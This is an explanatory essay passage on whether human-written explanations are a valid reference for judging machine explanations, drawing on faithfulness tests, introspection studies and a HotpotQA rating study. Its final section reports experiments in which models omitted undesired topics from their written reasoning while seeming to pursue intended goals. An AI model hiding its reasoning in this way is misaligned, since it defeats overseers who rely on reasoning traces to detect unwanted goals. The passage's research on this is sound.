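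A match with a human explanation can be informative if there is reason to expect the model to reason as people do, for example because it learned from human labels or highlights, but how informative it is depends on the explanation method. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model used the words people would mark. A fairly accurate method produces a matching explanation 90% of the time if the model used those words and 20% if it didn't, so a match raises the chance from 50% to 82%. The word list matches equally often whether or not the model used those words, so a match leaves the chance at 50%.

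Researchers therefore need another test to show that a method responds to the model before they can learn anything from a match. They can then use the human explanation to evaluate the model instead of the method. If an accurate method gets a low score on the hotel review, the score reveals a fault in the model.

Training a system on human explanations doesn't remove this difficulty. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a separate component trained to write explanations from human examples is likely to produce plausible text, but the text isn't guaranteed to describe how the model made its prediction.

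Tests without human references have weaknesses too. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests of faithfulness rely on one or more of three assumptions, which they don't necessarily endorse:

- Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

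Applied strictly, the first assumption would count against any method that gives different explanations for equally accurate copies of a model, as LRP did with CamemBERT. But the copies may have relied on different words. If so, the assumption is wrong and LRP may be right. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail a strict test on some input, because an explanation simplifies the model. They recommend measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful.

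### How the annotator reached a judgment

A researcher who wants models to reason as people do could use human explanations as a record of human reasoning. This works only if people know how they reach their judgments.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented evidence that people often don't know what caused their own choices. In one study, they posed as consumer researchers in a store and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected them when asked directly. The researchers had discovered the effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments.

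Another of their studies is closer to an annotation task. In it, 152 students read a scene from the novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Deleting the passage had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the scene, and average ratings differed by less than 0.1 on a 7-point scale. But 86% of the students who read the passage said it made the scene more moving. This resembles the comprehensiveness test for highlights, applied to readers instead of a model.

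Students who hadn't read the passage predicted almost the same effect as those who had read it reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgment by considering which causes would be plausible, not by observing their own reasoning. Their explanations are right when a plausible cause happens to be the real one. If so, a highlight shows what people think should influence a reader, and someone who had never made the judgment could have supplied it.

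The researchers acknowledged that some participants may have been right that another factor mattered more, and that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also acknowledged that they had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions turned out to be no better than the participants' reports. They did not claim that people can never report accurately.

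*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) disputes what the stockings study shows. Shoppers usually compare items one at a time from left to right. If they prefer each new pair unless it seems worse than the last, they will choose the rightmost pair when all the pairs are identical. They are still judging by quality, and position affects only the order of comparison. By analogy, a woman who views four apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one isn't unconsciously choosing by the day of the week. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the same study, argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself, which is the proper target of introspection.

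This defence may show that the shoppers described their criterion accurately, but it doesn't make their explanations true of the stockings. "I chose this pair for its quality" can correctly describe how someone decided even if the pair was no better than the others. A dataset that recorded quality as the reason for the label "best pair" would then contain a false explanation.

Newer evidence also suggests that people can report their reasons well. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic for homes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices.

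| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the studies of homes. To test whether participants had worked out their weights from their own choices, Morris and colleagues showed the choices to other people and paid them for accuracy. These observers' correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so the participants seem to have known something about their reasoning that outsiders couldn't see. Individual accuracy still ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted it.

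Annotators have a harder task than these participants did. The participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and they received a list of the nine possible reasons. In the studies of homes, about half of them used only one attribute, which is easy to report, though the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those participants were excluded. An annotator has to find the reasons in a text and explain a single judgment rather than a pattern across 100 choices.

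People may also recognize their reasons more easily than they can state them. Newell and Shanks describe a study in which doctors made prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts, each showing how strongly various factors had influenced one doctor's decisions, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This gives some support to procedures like VariErr's second round, where annotators judged explanations instead of writing them.

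Recognition wouldn't help if people sincerely endorse the wrong reason. Tan cites research on admissions decisions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race. Letting annotators choose their own labels, as LiveNLI did, wouldn't reveal this, because they would believe both the label and the justification.

### What makes the label correct

An explanation of why a label is correct doesn't have to describe anyone's thinking. "Dirty room" is a good reason to call a hotel review negative even if the annotator actually relied on its star rating. Other people can check the reason against the text, so this is the easiest interpretation of a human-written explanation to defend.

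Human explanations give different kinds of information about a label, however. Tan distinguishes three:

| Kind | What it provides | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal mechanism | the immediate steps from the text to the label | "It" refers to the album *No Way Out*, and "on July 1, 1997" says when it was released, so the album came out in 1997. |
| Evidence | the relevant parts of the text | the sentence that names the album and the sentence that gives the date |
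| Procedure | a rule for finding the label | Two people are married if "and his wife" appears between their names. |

Tan argues that evidence alone doesn't explain a label, because readers still have to work out how the evidence supports the label. A procedure can produce correct labels without giving the reason for them, just as someone can use a cash machine without understanding how it works. It can also produce incorrect ones. For example, given "Paul and his wife met Maria", the marriage rule would wrongly label Paul and Maria as married.

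If a person writes out the mechanism and a machine only points to the two sentences about the album, their explanations may agree completely, but a comparison of wording would give the machine a low score.

Mechanisms are closest to what people usually mean by an explanation, but Tan doubts that annotators can always provide them. One reason is that people can predict things they can't explain. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few could explain in detail why it does. Similarly, an annotator may know that people shouldn't slap strangers but be unable to explain why it's wrong.

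The other reason is that everyday explanations are incomplete. Even the explanation of the album's release date doesn't define a year or state the rules of logic it relies on. An incomplete explanation can still be true and useful, as Tan accepts. But if every annotator leaves out an obvious step, a machine explanation may score lower for including it.

Tan adds that people can write explanations for incorrect labels. A fluent explanation from an annotator is therefore weak evidence that the label is right or that the explanation supports it.

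Many language tasks arguably don't require deep explanations. Whether one sentence entails another depends largely on how competent readers understand them, so such a reader can identify the words that determine the answer without a theory of language. This reasoning works for tasks where human judgment determines the correct label, but not for other tasks.

Tan distinguishes emulation tasks from discovery tasks. In an emulation task, such as natural language inference, a model learns to copy judgments that people can already make. In a discovery task, the label comes from a real-world outcome, such as how popular a message becomes or whether a medical treatment works, so a model may find patterns that people have missed. An annotator who knows that a message became popular can suggest a reason, but has no special authority on whether it is right.

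Suppose that messages posted in the evening spread further, and a model has learned this from their timestamps. Annotators, however, think the popular messages spread because of their jokes, and highlight those. An accurate explanation of the model's prediction would highlight the timestamp and score 0 against the annotators' highlights. In the hotel review example, a score of 0 revealed a bad model, but here a good model gets the same score. Researchers would have to test whether posting time affects popularity, which the human explanations can't show.

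Sen and colleagues conclude that overlap with human highlights is the wrong test for discovery tasks. They also reject asking people to predict the model's behaviour for these tasks, because the model's purpose is to find patterns people don't expect.

### What people find convincing

A more modest claim for human references is that people will find machine explanations more convincing or useful if they resemble the references. Researchers can easily test this by asking people to rate the machine explanations.

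Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, did this with HotpotQA, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. Systems receive parts of ten articles and must give an answer and the sentences that support it. The dataset records which sentences people selected as support, and a public leaderboard ranks systems by a combined F1 score for answers and sentences. The researchers tested ten real systems and five artificial ones they built from the dataset's own answers and sentences. They had 75 crowd workers, five per system, each rate answers to 25 questions.

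The study compared the automatic scores with the human ratings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the measures agree on three out of four pairs. The leaderboard score correlated moderately with people's ratings of how well the explanation showed where the answer came from, but most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5.

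Schuff and colleagues also cite a study of written explanations for Bayesian networks, a type of probability model. The best of 11 automatic scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.39 on average. People's ratings of clarity and informativeness correlated with each other at 0.82, so noise in the ratings probably doesn't fully explain the automatic scores' weak result.

The artificial HotpotQA systems show the uses and limits of the reference sentences more clearly. Both ratings in the table are on a scale from 1 to 7.

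| What people saw | F1 against the reference sentences | Helps decide if the answer is correct | Helps understand how the model got the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, reference sentences | 1.00 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Correct answer, every sentence in the articles | 0.12 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Correct answer, random sentences | 0 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Random answer, reference sentences | 1.00 | 5.4 | 2.1 |

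People clearly preferred the reference sentences to random ones. But showing every sentence lowered the ratings by only about a point, even though F1 fell from 1.00 to 0.12. The reference sentences were still fairly useful when shown with a random answer, presumably because they helped people see that it was wrong. They did not help people understand where that answer came from, although their F1 was still perfect. A sentence can support the correct answer without explaining why a system gave a different one.

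Overlap could still be useful for comparing real systems, despite the weak correlations. Nine of the ten systems had similar F1 scores for their sentences (0.79 to 0.89) and similar ratings, so five raters per system had little difference to detect. Correct answers paired with the reference sentences came joint ninth out of 15 for overall usability, and Schuff and colleagues take this as a sign that the dataset's designers misjudged what users need. But this pairing was within 0.2 points of the best system on both ratings in the table, so the sentences may not have been the problem.

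Schuff and colleagues also found that the leaderboard score became less informative over time. Its correlation with human ratings was moderate for earlier systems but lower, and sometimes negative, for later ones. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Developers may have raised the score in ways that users didn't value. The trend is uncertain because it is based on only ten real systems spread over several years, but their advice to keep checking automatic scores against human ratings doesn't depend on it.

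High ratings don't always go with better decisions. Schuff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trusted one decision aid more and found it more helpful, but made significantly better decisions with another. Explanations can also influence the judgments they are meant to explain. For *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), researchers had a language model argue that an answer was plausible "no matter what", and also that an answer was implausible. They report that such arguments sway people's judgments of plausibility, which is another reason to collect explanations from people who haven't yet seen a machine's.

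### Whose explanations, and for which users?

An explanation that convinces one person may not convince another, so Sen and colleagues ask whose explanations should be the reference. Annotators interpret texts through their own experience, and researchers often remove texts that annotators disagree about. For a disputed concept such as sexism, those texts may show most clearly what people disagree about.

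They also ask which users the comparison is for. A content moderator or recruiter who acts on a model's output may want to know whether the model relies on the same evidence a person would. A social scientist looking for patterns in a large collection of texts may be more interested in unexpected explanations. High overlap with human highlights reassures the moderator, but the social scientist may learn little from it.

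Another question is whether the same person would give the same explanation twice. VariErr and the study of captions and photographs come close to answering it. But VariErr's annotators only judged their earlier explanations and didn't write new ones, and the people who explained captions and then photographs had different evidence the second time.

Researchers can't tell how much of the disagreement between annotators reflects real differences between them without knowing how consistently each annotator highlights the same text. Suppose an annotator highlights the same review twice, a month apart, and the two sets of highlights have an F1 of 0.70. An F1 of 0.70 between two annotators would then be no evidence that they read the review differently. Researchers could measure this consistency by giving annotators a small share of their items a second time.

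### When models write out their reasoning

Many language models now write out steps before they answer. These steps look like a person's reasoning, so researchers could compare them with solutions written by people. *State over Tokens* (2025) reviews evidence that limits what such a comparison can show. The steps can be a valid route to the answer and still omit factors that influenced it. Researchers have also trained models to write irrelevant steps and still answer accurately. People who read the steps fail to identify which parts of the text caused which others.

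A human solution can't reveal any of this, because it describes how to solve the problem, not what the model did. For some users, a description of how to solve the problem is enough. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the relative importance of plausibility and faithfulness depends on the application. A student who wants to learn how to solve an equation needs correct steps, whether or not the model used them, so a teacher's solution is a reasonable reference.

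Someone who reads a model's reasoning steps to check whether it is pursuing an unwanted goal needs to know what influenced the model. *State over Tokens* cites an experiment in which models seemed to follow their intended goals while leaving undesired topics out of their written reasoning. Such reasoning could closely match a human reference because it omitted what the reader was looking for.

Researchers who stop using human explanations as a reference still need a good test of faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, existing methods can lead to different conclusions for different tasks and models, and validating them remains an open problem.

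One option is to train a known tendency into a model. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained models on examples of, for instance, risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour. The models could then describe their new tendencies with significant accuracy, although nothing in the prompt mentioned them. The researchers could check these descriptions against the training, so they didn't need a human explanation as a reference. But the training may also have taught the models to describe themselves as risk-seeking without any access to their own decision-making. Nisbett and Wilson raised the same possibility about people, whose reports can be accurate without coming from introspection.
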